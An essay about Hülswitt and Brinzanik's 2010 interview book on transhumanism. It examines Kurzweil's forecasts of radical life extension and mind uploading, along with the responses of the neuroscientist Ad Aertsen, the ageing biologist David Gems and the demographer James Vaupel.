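# "Werden wir ewig leben?" by Tobias Hülswitt and Roman Brinzanik: origins, form and reception

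## How the book was planned and why it consists of interviews

*Werden wir ewig leben?* ("Will We Live Forever?") is a German non-fiction book by the novelist Tobias Hülswitt and the physicist Roman Brinzanik. Suhrkamp published it in Berlin in 2010. Its subtitle means "Conversations on the Future of Humans and Technology", and its 307 pages contain fourteen interviews with scientists, scholars, artists and a priest. Hülswitt and Brinzanik started from the forecasts of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects artificial intelligence to surpass human intelligence in every field, people to merge with their machines, and natural death to become avoidable. Kurzweil is an avowed transhumanist, someone who believes people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as disease, ageing and death. Two transhumanist hopes recur throughout the book: radical life extension,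 which means lengthening healthy human life by decades or centuries beyond the present maximum, and mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the brain in enough detail.

Hülswitt, born in Hanover in 1973, worked as a stonemason before he enrolled at the German literature institute in Leipzig in 1997. He published the novel *Saga* while still a student, according to *Tobias Hülswitt*, a short biography by Villa Aurora, the artists' residence where he later held a fellowship. By 2010 he was a freelance writer in Berlin and had taught at several art schools. Brinzanik, born in Czechoslovakia in 1969, had studied physics and philosophy, according to *Will we live forever?*, Suhrkamp's foreign rights page for the book. He worked at the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics in Berlin, where his research included the molecular causes of cancer and obesity.

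The book is volume 30 of edition unseld, a series of small paperbacks that began in 2008, according to the library record for Suhrkamp's *Edition Unseld* (2008). The news site Spiegel Online supported the series through a partnership. The philosopher Ansgar Beckermann had written a book on free will for the series at Suhrkamp's invitation, but the publisher then tried to move it to its academic list. In *Was Frau Unseld-Berkéwicz nicht mag, das druckt sie nicht* (autumn 2008), Beckermann quotes a letter in which the head of the firm told him that his text was too comprehensive and systematic for a series meant for essays and polemical debate. Beckermann writes as an injured party and suspected other motives, but the letter does state the official concept of the series. The book's fourteen conversations are certainly unsystematic, but they are less obviously polemical, since the two interviewers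 kept their own opinions back.

Suhrkamp's free sample includes the whole preface, the contents and the opening of the Kurzweil interview. A University of Freiburg website has the full text of Hülswitt and Brinzanik's *Wenn beide versuchen, sich anzupassen* ("When Both Try to Adapt"), the chapter with the brain researcher Ad Aertsen. The main guide to the other conversations is Brinzanik and Hülswitt's (2010) summary in *Das Versprechen ewigen Lebens* ("The Promise of Eternal Life"), an essay for Spiegel Online of 24 August 2010.

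### From one interview to fourteen

In 2006 a filmmaker friend from New York told Hülswitt about Kurzweil's books. Hülswitt does not name him in the preface, but the acknowledgements thank Richard Kroehling for pointing the authors to radical life extension and for helping with the first contact. Kroehling is very probably the friend, since Transformer Films' *2B Press Kit 2023* lists him as the director of *2B*, a film from a Brooklyn company about the moral and religious questions that biotechnology raises.

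From October to December 2007, Hülswitt was a fellow at the Villa Aurora in Los Angeles. According to the acknowledgements, the idea for the book took shape there, and the grant made his trip to Boston possible. He interviewed Kurzweil there on 10 January 2008. In the preface, he says he decided to interview more experts after this meeting, so the idea he brought from Los Angeles was perhaps still loose.

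The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed the conversation on 23 February 2008 under the headline "Werden wir ewig leben, Mister Kurzweil?", according to *Literaturliste*, a University of Innsbruck reading list. The book's title is the same question without the name.

That spring Hülswitt gave the interview to Brinzanik to read. Brinzanik found Kurzweil's speculations a peculiar mixture of faith in science, utopia and fantasy. After some thought he also found them useful as a provocation, and he joined the project. From then on the two did the interviews together unless the book notes otherwise. They met Aertsen in Freiburg on 19 August 2009, nineteen months after the Kurzweil interview in Boston. Because that interview took place before the other thirteen were planned, the interviewers already knew Kurzweil's theses when they met the later speakers.

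### A novelist's reasons

When Hülswitt first heard of Kurzweil, he was trying to find out how the structure of the stories people take in and pass on affects their sense of passing time and of their own death. In his half of the preface, he describes Kurzweil's theories as interesting for narrative theory as well as for the history of technology, and says that the book is a literary undertaking for him in more than its composition.

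The opening of the Boston interview shows what he meant. Hülswitt read Kurzweil the end of Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, where the poet predicts that he will live on in his readers' memory. He then quoted the critic Harold Bloom on the poet's rebellion against the necessity of death, and asked whether Kurzweil's work had begun with the same rebellion. Kurzweil said it had not, and traced his thinking to the problem of timing his inventions and to his own diabetes. He agreed that the fear of death inspires many stories, but did not accept that his forecast was one of them.

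In *Tobias Hülswitt*, his entry in a Villa Aurora booklet, Hülswitt writes that readers can also take the interview volume as a collection of stories about human beings and their mortality. He calls this genre "Real Fiction" and adds that, in case it did not exist yet, he thought it up half asleep in a reading chair that Bertolt Brecht had left at the villa. Brinzanik and Hülswitt are more exact in their essay for Spiegel Online, where they report that the scientists proved to be superb storytellers. The scientists' story of the human being rests on scientific knowledge, which gives it the authority of a story that nobody seems to have invented.

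The label is at odds with the publisher's advertising, in which Suhrkamp stresses the facts by assuring foreign publishers that the book "is not science fiction!" Hülswitt's term keeps the word "fiction", presumably because somebody still has to choose among the facts and decide what they mean for human life. In the book's epigraph, Walter Benjamin writes that the storyteller has borrowed his authority from death. Hülswitt's new storytellers take theirs from research, some of which aims to postpone death, so the subject concerns a novelist professionally as well as personally.

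Hülswitt also wanted a text whose parts mirror one another, as an emblem of how closely all disciplines now interlock. The idea has a background in his other work. He had co-founded the Korsakow Institute for Nonlinear Narrative Culture, named after a computer program for films without a fixed sequence. *Wer oder was ist Korsakow?*, an unsigned set of questions and answers from the institute, sets out the principles of these films. Such a film has no plot and consists of short units, each of which must stand on its own. A common style and a "thematic bracket" (translated), meaning the question behind the film, hold the units together, and the viewer makes the connections. The institute objects to plot because, it argues, people who understand their lives as one rounded story, with conflict, development and an ending, panic when their lives do not fit.

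The interview book clearly resembles a Korsakow film, although its pages have a fixed order and the institute's text does not mention it. Each conversation can stand alone, and a shared theme links them where a treatise would use an argument. According to the institute, a Korsakow film has only questions; Hülswitt writes in the preface that the book should raise necessary questions and give no final answers. Even Brinzanik, in his half, calls the treatment "spotlight-like" and describes illness, suffering and death as the "bracket" between the sciences and the arts (both translated), words the institute also uses. In *Narrating the Twenty‐First Century*, Halverson (2018) examines how far Hülswitt applied his narrative theory in his own writing. Her four examples do not include the interviews, though the question suits them well.

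### A physicist's reasons

Brinzanik's motives were more practical. He wanted to explain recent science to general readers and contribute to a public debate across disciplines that he thought necessary. He considered Kurzweil's extrapolations extreme but thought they reflected real trends. Projects that had recently been science fiction were appearing in professional journals, and the path from basic research to medical application had never seemed so short. Information technology had already changed everyone's everyday life, and he thought biology, nanotechnology and neuroscience were gaining the power to do the same.

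He lists the questions that were to guide the conversations:

- What ethical and social questions follow from the newest findings and technologies?
- What follows for philosophy and for the way human beings understand themselves?
- How do these developments affect the individual and the individual's psyche?
- How do they interact with religion, art and literature?

Behind these he sees the questions Immanuel Kant thought fundamental: what can I know, what should I do, what may I hope, and, summing up all three, what is a human being? Radical life extension became a central motif because it showed most drastically how the human condition might change, and because every discipline in the book has to deal with illness and death in some way.

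This is also why Brinzanik accepted the interview form. He said it would have been either presumptuous or naive to treat questions of that size systematically and conclusively, especially in a volume of conversations. He wanted a subjective introduction that would prompt readers to do their own research. The interviewees were to report on their own work, but speculation, hope and doubt were equally welcome. A review article has little room for these, and scientists often say things in conversation that they would not put in a paper.

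### How the conversations work

Brinzanik describes the plan as a mesh of conversations that refer to one another and start from the Kurzweil interview. He and Hülswitt linked the interviews partly by asking different people the same questions, such as whether they would like to live for 400 years. Aertsen, who was asked this at the end of his interview, thought he would not, and the ethicist Bert Gordijn had no interest either, while the artist Daan Roosegaarde was all for it. The question needs no expertise, so a brain researcher and an artist can answer it equally well.

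The editing creates other links between the interviews. In his half of the preface, Brinzanik brings together six speakers' views on what "natural" means for a human being, although the six never discussed it together. They range from the biologist Peter Gruss, who doubts that people have a natural lifespan at all, to Gordijn, who fears that the fading line between natural and artificial will cause an almost existential confusion. Brinzanik ends by wishing for a debate free of excessive fear, groundless euphoria and too much ignorance. Aertsen says something very similar about fearful visions and ignorance in his own chapter, but the mention of euphoria is Brinzanik's addition.

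Hülswitt reports that he and Brinzanik often played devil's advocate so that each speaker could state his position as sharply as possible. In their conversation with Aertsen, they change sides depending on the topic. When Aertsen doubts that he will live to see a full understanding of the brain, Hülswitt replies with Kurzweil's argument that computing power grows exponentially, so perhaps he will. Later Aertsen wonders who would pay for enhancement, in this case implants that improve the minds of healthy people rather than treat illness. Brinzanik suggests the entertainment industry. Aertsen says one would still need people mad enough to give twenty or thirty years to it, and Brinzanik suggests company laboratories. On mind uploading, however, the interviewers are the sceptics. Brinzanik asks whether a mathematical model could ever have exactly the properties of a real brain, and Hülswitt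 objects that a copy of his mind on a hard disk might live forever, but he would not.

The interviewers also divided the work. Hülswitt tends to ask about personal motives, language and law, while Brinzanik quotes the research literature and asks how a device works. Kurzweil spoke only with Hülswitt and, at least in the opening pages, faced easier questioning. Shortly before his sixtieth birthday, he said that biological tests put his age at forty. When Hülswitt asked whether such tests could be trusted, Kurzweil said that people might dispute them but that he thought they were right. A biologist might have asked more about the tests, but the conversation moved on to the 200 or so food supplements Kurzweil took every day.

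The published interviews are a composed text. In the acknowledgements, Hülswitt and Brinzanik thank five people for help with transcription and two for rough translations, so some of the conversations evidently took place in another language.

### The speakers and their order

The contents list the speakers as follows.

| No. | Speaker | Field | First page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ray Kurzweil | Invention, futurology | 15 |
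| 2 | Peter Gruss | Cell biology; president of the Max Planck Society | 35 |
| 3 | Hans R. Schöler | Stem cell research | 58 |
| 4 | David Gems | Biology of ageing | 81 |
| 5 | Jean-Marie Lehn | Chemistry (Nobel laureate) | 100 |
| 6 | Luc Steels | Artificial intelligence | 118 |
| 7 | Ad Aertsen | Brain research, neuroprostheses | 137 |
| 8 | Wolf Singer | Brain research | 158 |
| 9 | Bert Gordijn | Ethics of technology | 187 |
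| 10 | James W. Vaupel | Demography | 212 |
| 11 | Aaron Ben-Ze'ev | Philosophy, research on emotions | 226 |
| 12 | Friedhelm Mennekes | Jesuit priest; religion and art | 243 |
| 13 | Daan Roosegaarde | Interactive art | 262 |
| 14 | Hans-Ulrich Treichel | Literature | 280 |

(A neuroprosthesis is a device that replaces a lost function of the nervous system, such as a cochlear implant for hearing.)

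The book opens with an engineer's forecast, a plan to rebuild the human body. Seven conversations with natural scientists follow and fill about half the book, moving from cells and ageing through chemistry to machines and the brain. The subject changes with the Gordijn interview, on page 187, to what a good life would be, and the remaining speakers discuss society, love, religion and art. Vaupel is the exception in this second half, because he is an empirical researcher and discusses the rise in life expectancy that has already happened. His interview is the tenth, so readers reach his data long after the forecast. The final chapter takes its title from the philosopher Helmuth Plessner's thesis that human beings are artificial by nature, and its speaker is a novelist for whom the human body was never purely natural.

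The selection of interviewees leans towards the Max Planck Society. Gruss was its president, Schöler and Vaupel directed two of its institutes, and Brinzanik worked at another. These connections surely helped to secure the interviews, and the three interviewees are eminent researchers. But Brinzanik was also playing devil's advocate to the president of the organisation that employed him.

### Three gaps and a missing verdict

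Hülswitt himself names three problems with the book. Only men speak in it. It discusses the unjust global distribution of the benefits of modern health technology only briefly and in few places. It also largely leaves out the role of the economy in technological progress, which he says was "for economic reasons" (translated). He thought all three problems were worth correcting in later projects.

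The second and third gaps are related, because what a treatment costs largely decides who gets it. Aertsen ended his chapter by saying, unprompted, that the technologies would not be free and that a health insurer or a government might end up deciding who deserved them. An economist or a specialist in global health among the fourteen interviewees could have taken this up in the next conversation. The absence of women also weakens the book, because Hülswitt and Brinzanik wanted personal hopes and doubts as well as expertise, and an all-male group offers a narrow sample of those.

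Hülswitt and Brinzanik withheld their own ethical judgement for two reasons. Quick verdicts would have got in the way of their curiosity about what in Kurzweil's theses was serious and what was science fiction, and their views kept changing. Hülswitt at first felt something between dismay and distress at the prospect of people leaving their biological constitution behind. While talking to Lehn, he first thought that this might resemble moving out of one's parents' house, with relief and a sense of the world opening up. He grew calmer after that, but the thought of engineering the climate and the Earth itself, which became the subject of a sequel, horrified him even more than the first prospect had.

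The Lehn episode is the best argument for Hülswitt and Brinzanik's restraint. If Hülswitt had settled his opinion in Boston, he would probably not have thought of comparing the change Kurzweil foresees to leaving home. Readers who know how he came to the comparison can ask whether they agree with it. It may not hold, because people who leave home keep their bodies and can go back for a visit, and it is disputed whether either would be true after the change Kurzweil foresees. Hülswitt presents the comparison as a thought that came to him and does not defend it.

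The drawback of this restraint is that nobody in the book settles anything. Kurzweil is interviewed first and has no later chapter in which to answer the specialists who follow him. When two speakers disagree, readers have to work out for themselves whether the dispute is about evidence or about what makes life worth living. The book's physicist co-author could have helped them with disputes about evidence, though not with the other kind.

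Brinzanik and Hülswitt were less reticent in their essay for Spiegel Online, where they state that the scientists all thought eternal life on Earth improbable and mind uploading impossible. In the one chapter that allows a full comparison, Aertsen's view of uploading was less absolute. He said that the main obstacles were conceptual and that he did not expect anyone to overcome them in the foreseeable future. The essay ends with Brinzanik and Hülswitt's own worry that re-equipping the human body might estrange people from the world and from themselves. People might then never find the fulfilment they need to die in peace, and so keep accumulating years, power and money in the hope of finding it later.

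## The conversations on machines and the brain

In his interview, Kurzweil makes two claims about how people might escape death. The first is that medicine will learn to keep the body alive indefinitely. The second is that a person is a pattern of information, which could in principle outlast any particular body. The work of Aertsen, Steels and Singer relates most closely to the second claim, because they study brains and intelligence.

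### A person as a pattern

Early in the Boston interview, Hülswitt complimented Kurzweil by calling him "a very interesting pattern" (translated), and Kurzweil was pleased. In the printed conversation, Kurzweil says that much of the matter in his body is different from a few days earlier, while the pattern persists. He therefore regards patterns as the basic reality, and he gives a short history of the universe in those terms. In his account, carbon can store information because it can bond in four directions. DNA works like a software program, and it evolved until there were brains, which can take in and keep information. On this view, a memory or a skill is a file that someone carries in the brain.

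The turnover of matter suggests that a person can survive a gradual exchange of material, which few people would dispute. But for mind uploading, Kurzweil needs the stronger claim that the pattern is sufficient, so that the same person would exist wherever somebody reproduced it. Hülswitt raised this difficulty later, in Freiburg.

Kurzweil also had an explanation for why people resist the idea of living forever. He said that as long as death was unavoidable, it was reasonable to call it good or liberating, because this allowed people to carry on. He thinks they still do this out of habit, although they now have an alternative.

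### Three bridges

The alternative is a plan in three stages, which he calls bridges because each has to keep a person alive until the next is ready. The first is present knowledge about staying healthy. He said in January 2008 that with it even people of his generation could still be in good shape fifteen years later. The second is biotechnology, which would let people reprogramme the body's biochemistry. The third is nanotechnology, with tiny robots inside the body that would enable people to live forever.

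Kurzweil was already on the first bridge. He developed type 2 diabetes at 35, found that the usual treatments made it worse, and decided to approach the disease as an engineer. He told Hülswitt that he had cured it with food supplements and lifestyle changes. By 2008 he had cut his supplements from 250 pills a day to 200. He was also developing a protective coating, a sort of nanoscale cage, to carry the substances through the digestive tract into the blood, and thought this might reduce the number to between 80 and 100. In 2024 TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* gave the reported number as 80.

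Kurzweil's dates come from a method he developed for business. He said that most inventors fail because their timing is wrong, and that he had ten employees collecting data on technologies for mathematical forecasting models. His example is a reading machine for blind people that fits into a mobile phone. In 2002 his company calculated that the necessary technology would be small, powerful and cheap enough in 2006. It began development straight away and had the product ready in 2006. Kurzweil thinks he can use the same models to forecast twenty or thirty years ahead.

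### The premise that carries the argument

In their essay for Spiegel Online, Brinzanik and Hülswitt summarise the reasoning behind the medical forecast. It has three steps:

1. Computing power grows exponentially.
2. Biology and medicine have become information sciences, at the latest since the sequencing of human DNA and the rise of bioinformatics.
3. Medical progress will therefore accelerate exponentially too, until people in principle no longer have to die.

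The first step has the best support. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, Kurzweil said that computation per dollar had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. The talk is transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent appearances on the website LifeArchitect. But the argument depends on the second step. If biology is only partly an information science, faster computers speed up only part of medicine, and the slowest remaining part limits overall progress.

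The reading machine is not evidence for this. Kurzweil had developed text-to-speech synthesis in 1976, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), so he knew what the device had to do and needed only smaller and cheaper parts. In 2008 nobody had a treatment for ageing that lacked only parts. Genome sequencing is better evidence. The first human genome took thirteen years and several hundred million dollars to sequence, and in 2010 Brinzanik and Hülswitt expected that within a few years sequencing one would take a day and cost $1,000. But reading a genome is the part of biology that most resembles data processing. To extend life, researchers also have to find out what to change, and then wait to see whether patients live longer.

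Kurzweil's weakest evidence is his own diabetes. He concluded from it that if he could overcome this disease with the right combination of ideas, he could overcome any disease. But his case is less clear than he told Hülswitt. In StarTalk's *Could We Someday Live Forever?*, an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, he says that he has had diabetes for forty years and kept it under control. In Barcelona he said "I have diabetes" and showed his audience an artificial pancreas that he wears outside his body. He may well have had no symptoms in 2008, but he still had the disease. Tyson pointed out that replacing an organ with a device is different from a cure.

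### Aertsen's bottleneck

Aertsen is a physicist by training and once worked for the cybernetician Valentino Braitenberg. He does not dispute the growth of computing. In the interview with Hülswitt and Brinzanik, he says that researchers can already simulate 100,000 nerve cells, as many as a cubic millimetre of brain contains, in almost real time, but that they know too little about what to simulate. He says they do not know whether nerve cells connect with specific partners or at random, how the connections develop, or how such a network learns.

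He illustrates the size of the task with figures from the mouse. Besides the cells, that cubic millimetre holds 400 metres of dendrites, the fibres that bring signals to a cell, and 4 kilometres of axons, which carry signals away. Each cell has 10,000 synapses, the contact points where one cell passes a signal to another, compared with about 20,000 in humans. An elementary component of a computer has between one and five connections, which is one reason Aertsen considers the computer a poor metaphor for the brain. Another is that the brain's network is laid out with hubs, like Lufthansa's in Frankfurt, so a signal can get from any brain cell to any other in three or four steps.

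Researchers disagreed about how much biological detail a brain model should include. Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne wanted to reproduce cells and their connections in as much detail as possible. Aertsen's group reduced each cell to between two and four equations and added complexity only where necessary. Brinzanik asked Aertsen to imagine that nanotechnology had produced computers able to simulate a human brain down to its elementary particles. Aertsen expected interesting discoveries but feared that the simulation would only double the problem, because there would then be two brains to explain. For him, understanding the brain meant having a theory, building only what was necessary according to that theory, and finding that the result behaved like the original.

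This is a good objection to the idea that a replica would explain the brain. It is weaker against uploading, since someone who wants to survive in a computer needs only a working copy. Another of Aertsen's points matters more for uploading, namely that any imperfect copy leaves something out, and without a theory nobody knows what it can safely leave out.

However, progress does not always depend on understanding. In 2009 Brinzanik remarked that the best computers in the world could not calculate the folding of a single protein atom by atom. By 2025 Kurzweil was citing AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learnt from known structures instead of simulating the motion of the atoms, so it avoided the problem Brinzanik described. This counts in Kurzweil's favour, but AlphaFold had a large stock of known protein structures to learn from, and no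 comparable stock of uploaded minds exists.

### The copy objection

Brinzanik raised the idea of uploading by citing the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who had speculated in 2009 that a perfect digital copy of a brain would one day let people transfer their consciousness to a computer. Aertsen replied that researchers would first have to understand how a network becomes cleverer through experience, what state a brain is in when a person is searching for something, and what happens in several people's brains when they talk or dance together.

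Hülswitt's objection that an upload is only a copy would stand even if researchers had worked through the whole list. His own consciousness, he said, would still be where it was before. While he is sitting next to the computer, it is hard to maintain that he has moved into it, and if he then dies, it is equally hard to see how his death could turn the copy into him. A defender of the pattern view can reply that both are Hülswitt at first, because both have the pattern, and become two people only as their experiences diverge. This reply is consistent, but it leaves out most of what people want from immortality, because the original Hülswitt would still die.

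Aertsen agreed, but said that interaction was what mattered, because if the thing in the hardware could not make itself known, it might as well not be there. This answered a slightly different question, since interaction could help other people detect a mind in the machine without telling Hülswitt whether that mind was his. Aertsen added that he did not think any of this was an urgent problem.

Kurzweil has kept to the pattern view. In the interview with Tyson, he said he expected technology to back up everything people think by the 2040s, just as he could throw his phone into a river and recreate it from its backup. The comparison does not show that a person would survive being replaced by a copy, because the phone's owner is not the thing being replaced.

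### Devices and the brains that adapt to them

Aertsen was much more hopeful about neuroprostheses. A cochlear implant replaces the damaged hair cells of the inner ear by electrically stimulating the nerve endings behind them. This sounds completely different from normal hearing, and the brain has to learn to make sense of it. Aertsen cited Michael Merzenich, who helped develop the implants. Merzenich's group had rightly considered it essential to understand the neural code for hearing, but the patients' ability to learn turned out to matter even more. Aertsen expected learning to be just as important with artificial retinas, which were then in clinical trials. He expected wearers to mistake walls for windows at first and walk into them.

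His own group was working on a further complication that arises when the device also learns from its mistakes. Brain and machine then each adjust to the other as it changes, and they may not converge. The chapter takes its title, "When Both Try to Adapt", from this problem.

The implants help to explain why Aertsen was confident about prostheses but doubtful about uploading. A living brain adapts to an implant and so makes up for much of what the engineers have not understood. He even saw no fundamental obstacle to an artificial hippocampus, which would replace a part of the brain that helps to form memories. An upload would have no living brain to adapt, so the engineers would also have to reproduce the ability to learn.

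Aertsen said he would be glad if patients who could no longer use their muscles could at least move a computer cursor with their brain signals. By October 2024, Kurzweil could cite two paralysed patients who controlled a computer in this way with implants from the company Neuralink. Aertsen did not believe, however, in chips that improve the minds of healthy people.

Hülswitt asked who would be responsible for an accident. Aertsen imagined a patient who kills someone with a motor prosthesis and then claims that its maker misread his thoughts. He said it was difficult to decide whether the maker would have to answer for this in court, and he left the question open. Mutual adaptation makes it harder, because after the patient and the device have adjusted to each other for months, it may be unclear which of them caused an error.

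He was firmer on military enhancement. He said the armed forces supported part of the American research on prostheses, and he could imagine them being interested in pilots who control additional equipment with their brain activity. He compared this with *Universal Soldier*, a 1992 film about technically upgraded troops, and opposed spending public money on it. This position is narrower than a ban because it does not cover private funding. But taken literally, it would already exclude the military-supported American research he had described, because taxpayers finance armies.

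### Intelligence as a label

Hülswitt suggested that intelligence sounded like something ethereal in search of a carrier. Aertsen replied that it was a label people give to a machine, or to anyone else, for a certain performance, much as they certify a wine. He had the idea partly from Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, in which simple machines gain new parts, such as a memory, one at a time. An observer who sees only their behaviour credits them with more and more intelligence and eventually with free will, which the builder never put in. Aertsen was even willing to call the traffic in Beijing intelligent if it organises itself so that people get where they want to go.

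Aertsen's chapter comes between Steels's chapter on artificial intelligence, "The Key to Intelligence" (translated), and Singer's "In Search of the Connection between Matter and Mind" (translated), which at 29 pages is the longest in the book. Both titles present their subjects as things still to be discovered. Aertsen's answer is more sober. If he is right, there may be no single key to intelligence, only many different performances that people put under one name. He also says that he does not know how to put consciousness or free will into scientific terms at all.

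### A verdict firmer than the interview

In their essay, Brinzanik and Hülswitt attribute to seven scientists, among them Aertsen, Steels and Singer, the view that eternal life on Earth is unlikely and uploading "simply impossible" (translated). Aertsen was more guarded on both points. Asked whether people would one day rebuild human intelligence and consciousness, he said he could not tell whether this was realistic. Nobody asked him directly about eternal life. When Hülswitt asked whether his research would contribute to radical life extension, he replied that it might improve the lives of stroke patients, for example, but would probably not make anyone live drastically longer.

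Uploading would be impossible only if some principle ruled it out, and Aertsen names none. He describes gaps in knowledge that researchers may one day fill. The arguments in his chapter that could support the word "impossible" are the interviewers': Hülswitt's copy objection and Brinzanik's doubt about mathematical models of the brain. On this point the essay's verdict is closer to the interviewers' scepticism than to Aertsen's.

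### The forecasts since 2010

Kurzweil's fifteen-year period ended in January 2023. He had said only that people of his generation could still be in good shape by then, and he evidently was. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports on a lecture he gave in October 2025, at 77. But many people reach that age in good health without taking 200 pills a day, so his case is weak evidence for the method.

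The second bridge is the harder test. Kurzweil now speaks of "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress gives people back a year of life for every year that passes. In the interview with Tyson, recorded before Kurzweil's 2024 book appeared, he expected to reach it by 2029. In both of his 2025 talks he said about 2032, the date Gefen (2026) also reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. Kurzweil has also become more careful about the goal. In 2008 the third bridge was supposed to let people live forever, but he later said "I don't guarantee immortality" in an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, carried on Jefferson Public Radio's website. According to Gefen, most attempts to treat ageing, such as partly reprogramming damaged cells, are still in cell studies, animal trials or early research on humans.

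At MIT, Kurzweil predicted that simulated "digital trials" would replace medical trials on people. His argument depends on something like this, because a trial of a drug against ageing has to wait for its subjects to age, and computers can shorten the wait only if a simulated body can stand in for a real one. To build that simulation, researchers would need to know in detail how the body works, which is the same bottleneck Aertsen described.

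Kurzweil's predictions about artificial intelligence have held up much better. In 1999 he predicted that computers would reach the human level by 2029, while by his account most experts at a Stanford conference thought it would take a hundred years. By late 2026 AI systems match or surpass specialists in much intellectual work, including mathematics and programming. The forecast at the start of the book requires them to overtake people in every field, which they have not done, but it no longer seems far-fetched. By Aertsen's standard they count as intelligent wherever they perform well. They achieved this without copying a brain, so their success is not in itself a step towards uploading.

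Aertsen's figures can now be checked directly against a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025 in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The researchers first recorded the activity of around 75,000 nerve cells while the mouse looked at moving images. They then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices, photographed these with electron microscopes and used AI to reconstruct the cells, according to the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain*.

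| In a cubic millimetre of mouse brain | Aertsen, 2009 | MICrONS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | about 100,000 nerve cells | more than 200,000 cells |
| Length of axons | 4 km | 4 km |
| Synapses | about 1 billion (100,000 × 10,000) | about 523 million |

The cell counts are not directly comparable because brain tissue also contains cells other than nerve cells. Aertsen's axon figure matches the new one. His synapse figure is about twice the count, which is a modest error for an estimate of this kind.

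The map also bears on one of Aertsen's open questions. Accompanying studies found a general principle in how excitatory nerve cells, which activate other cells, connect with one another, so their wiring is not simply random. But researchers have proofread only a subset of the cells, and the slices preserve one animal's brain at a single moment, so they cannot show how the connections change while a mouse learns. Aertsen wanted researchers to understand anatomy and physiology, and next learning, before anyone attempted an upload.

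## The conversations on ageing, society, religion and art

Kurzweil's other claim, that medicine will learn to keep the body alive indefinitely, depends on biologists slowing ageing and eventually stopping it, not on copying anyone's mind. David Gems, a biologist of ageing at University College London and the fourth speaker in the book, thinks they can probably slow ageing but regards stopping it as a very remote possibility.

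### Ageing without a purpose

In Brinzanik and Hülswitt's summary, Gems says that modern evolutionary theory treats death from old age as a by-product of evolution, with no more function than a man's nipples. He disagrees with the many people who assume that ageing has a function. *The aging-disease false dichotomy* (2015) describes the traditional form of this belief, in which the old and worn out make way for the young to secure the survival of the species.

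Gems (2011) explains in *Tragedy and delight* that natural selection removes a harmful mutation only if its carriers leave fewer descendants. A mutation that kills people at fifteen soon disappears, but people killed by one at eighty have already passed it to their children. Mutations with harmful late effects therefore accumulate in a population, especially when the same gene variants help people to reproduce while they are young. Gems concludes that ageing is a lethal genetic disease that everybody has. Some people object that a universal condition cannot be a disease, but he answers that this is like denying that the Basenji is a dog because it does not bark.

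This matters for medicine because the diseases of old age come in groups. A patient who survives heart trouble thanks to blood pressure drugs may then develop cancer and dementia, so a cure for any one of these adds little to life expectancy. A drug that slowed ageing itself would delay them all, and Gems told the interviewers that such a drug was likely in the not too distant future.

Gems bases his optimism on animal experiments. Brinzanik and Hülswitt report that genetic manipulation had lengthened the lives of worms tenfold, of flies by 80 to 100 per cent and of mice by up to 50 per cent. The gains shrink as the animals become more like humans, so the figure for mice is the most relevant, though even that may be too high for people. Gems cites a tentative projection by his colleague Richard Miller of an average human lifespan of 112 years and a maximum of 140. That average is 40 per cent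 above 80, which is within the range for mice.

Researchers have since found other ways to lengthen animals' lives. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) mentions the removal of "zombie-like" cells, which have stopped working and inflame the cells around them. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), which the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks co-wrote, is more sceptical. It argues that the body's parts depend on one another so closely that inhibiting ageing without damaging side effects is extremely hard.

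Stem cells, which can still develop into different types of cell, offer another approach. According to Brinzanik and Hülswitt, researchers had already used them in animals to regrow damaged tissue and even organs as complex as the lung, and to heal paraplegia. The chapter with the stem cell researcher Hans Schöler is called "The Aged Portrait of Dorian Gray" (translated), after Oscar Wilde's novel about a man who stays young while his portrait ages. Regenerative medicine replaces what has worn out and need not change the speed of ageing. The philosophers Knell and Weber (2009), in *Länger leben?* ("Living Longer?"), an anthology to which Gems contributed, also distinguish between replacing what has worn out and slowing ageing. They add that either strategy, if taken far enough, would lead to "biological immortality", meaning a lifespan of indefinite length, although people could still die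 in accidents.

Peter Gruss's doubt that humans have a natural lifespan fits Gems's theory well, since a process without a purpose has no intended end. But a body can wear out by about 120 even if no gene sets that age. Brinzanik and Hülswitt write that the maximum lifespan was rising too, and give the record as 122 years. The record is weak evidence of a rise, because its holder, Jeanne Calment, had died in 1997 and nobody had lived longer since. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) states that average life expectancy is rising while the maximum is not. He still sides with Gruss against a fixed limit, arguing that treatments that slow ageing also raise the maximum in animals and that medicine has not yet applied them to humans.

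The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn went further than Gruss. In the preface, Brinzanik and Hülswitt report his view that change is part of being human. If he is right, we can't object to a drug against ageing just because it would alter human nature. But his view doesn't help us choose between good and bad alterations, since both would be equally human.

### A quarter of a year per year

James Vaupel discussed how much life expectancy has already risen. Brinzanik and Hülswitt write that in the developed countries it had risen by 2.5 years per decade, or six hours per day, for 160 years. This took life expectancy from 40 to 80.

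Progress at this rate leads to long lives but not to endless ones. Suppose a child is born when life expectancy is 80. While the child lives those 80 years, life expectancy rises by another 20. During the extra 20 years it rises by 5, during those 5 by 1.25, and so on. Each addition is a quarter of the one before, so the total is

80 + 20 + 5 + 1.25 + … = 80 ÷ (1 − ¼) ≈ 107 years.

This calculation is rough, because life expectancy is an average and a poor guide to how long any one person will live, but it shows the threshold. If medicine added a full year per year, the additions would stop shrinking and the total would have no limit. That rate, four times the historical one, is Kurzweil's "longevity escape velocity".

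Some writers expect the rate at which life expectancy rises to jump. In *Escape Velocity*, Aubrey de Grey (2004) agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, that a modest success in science often leads to advances far beyond anyone's expectations. That does happen, but the 160 years in Brinzanik and Hülswitt's figures include the arrival of antibiotics, and by their account the rise was continuous throughout.

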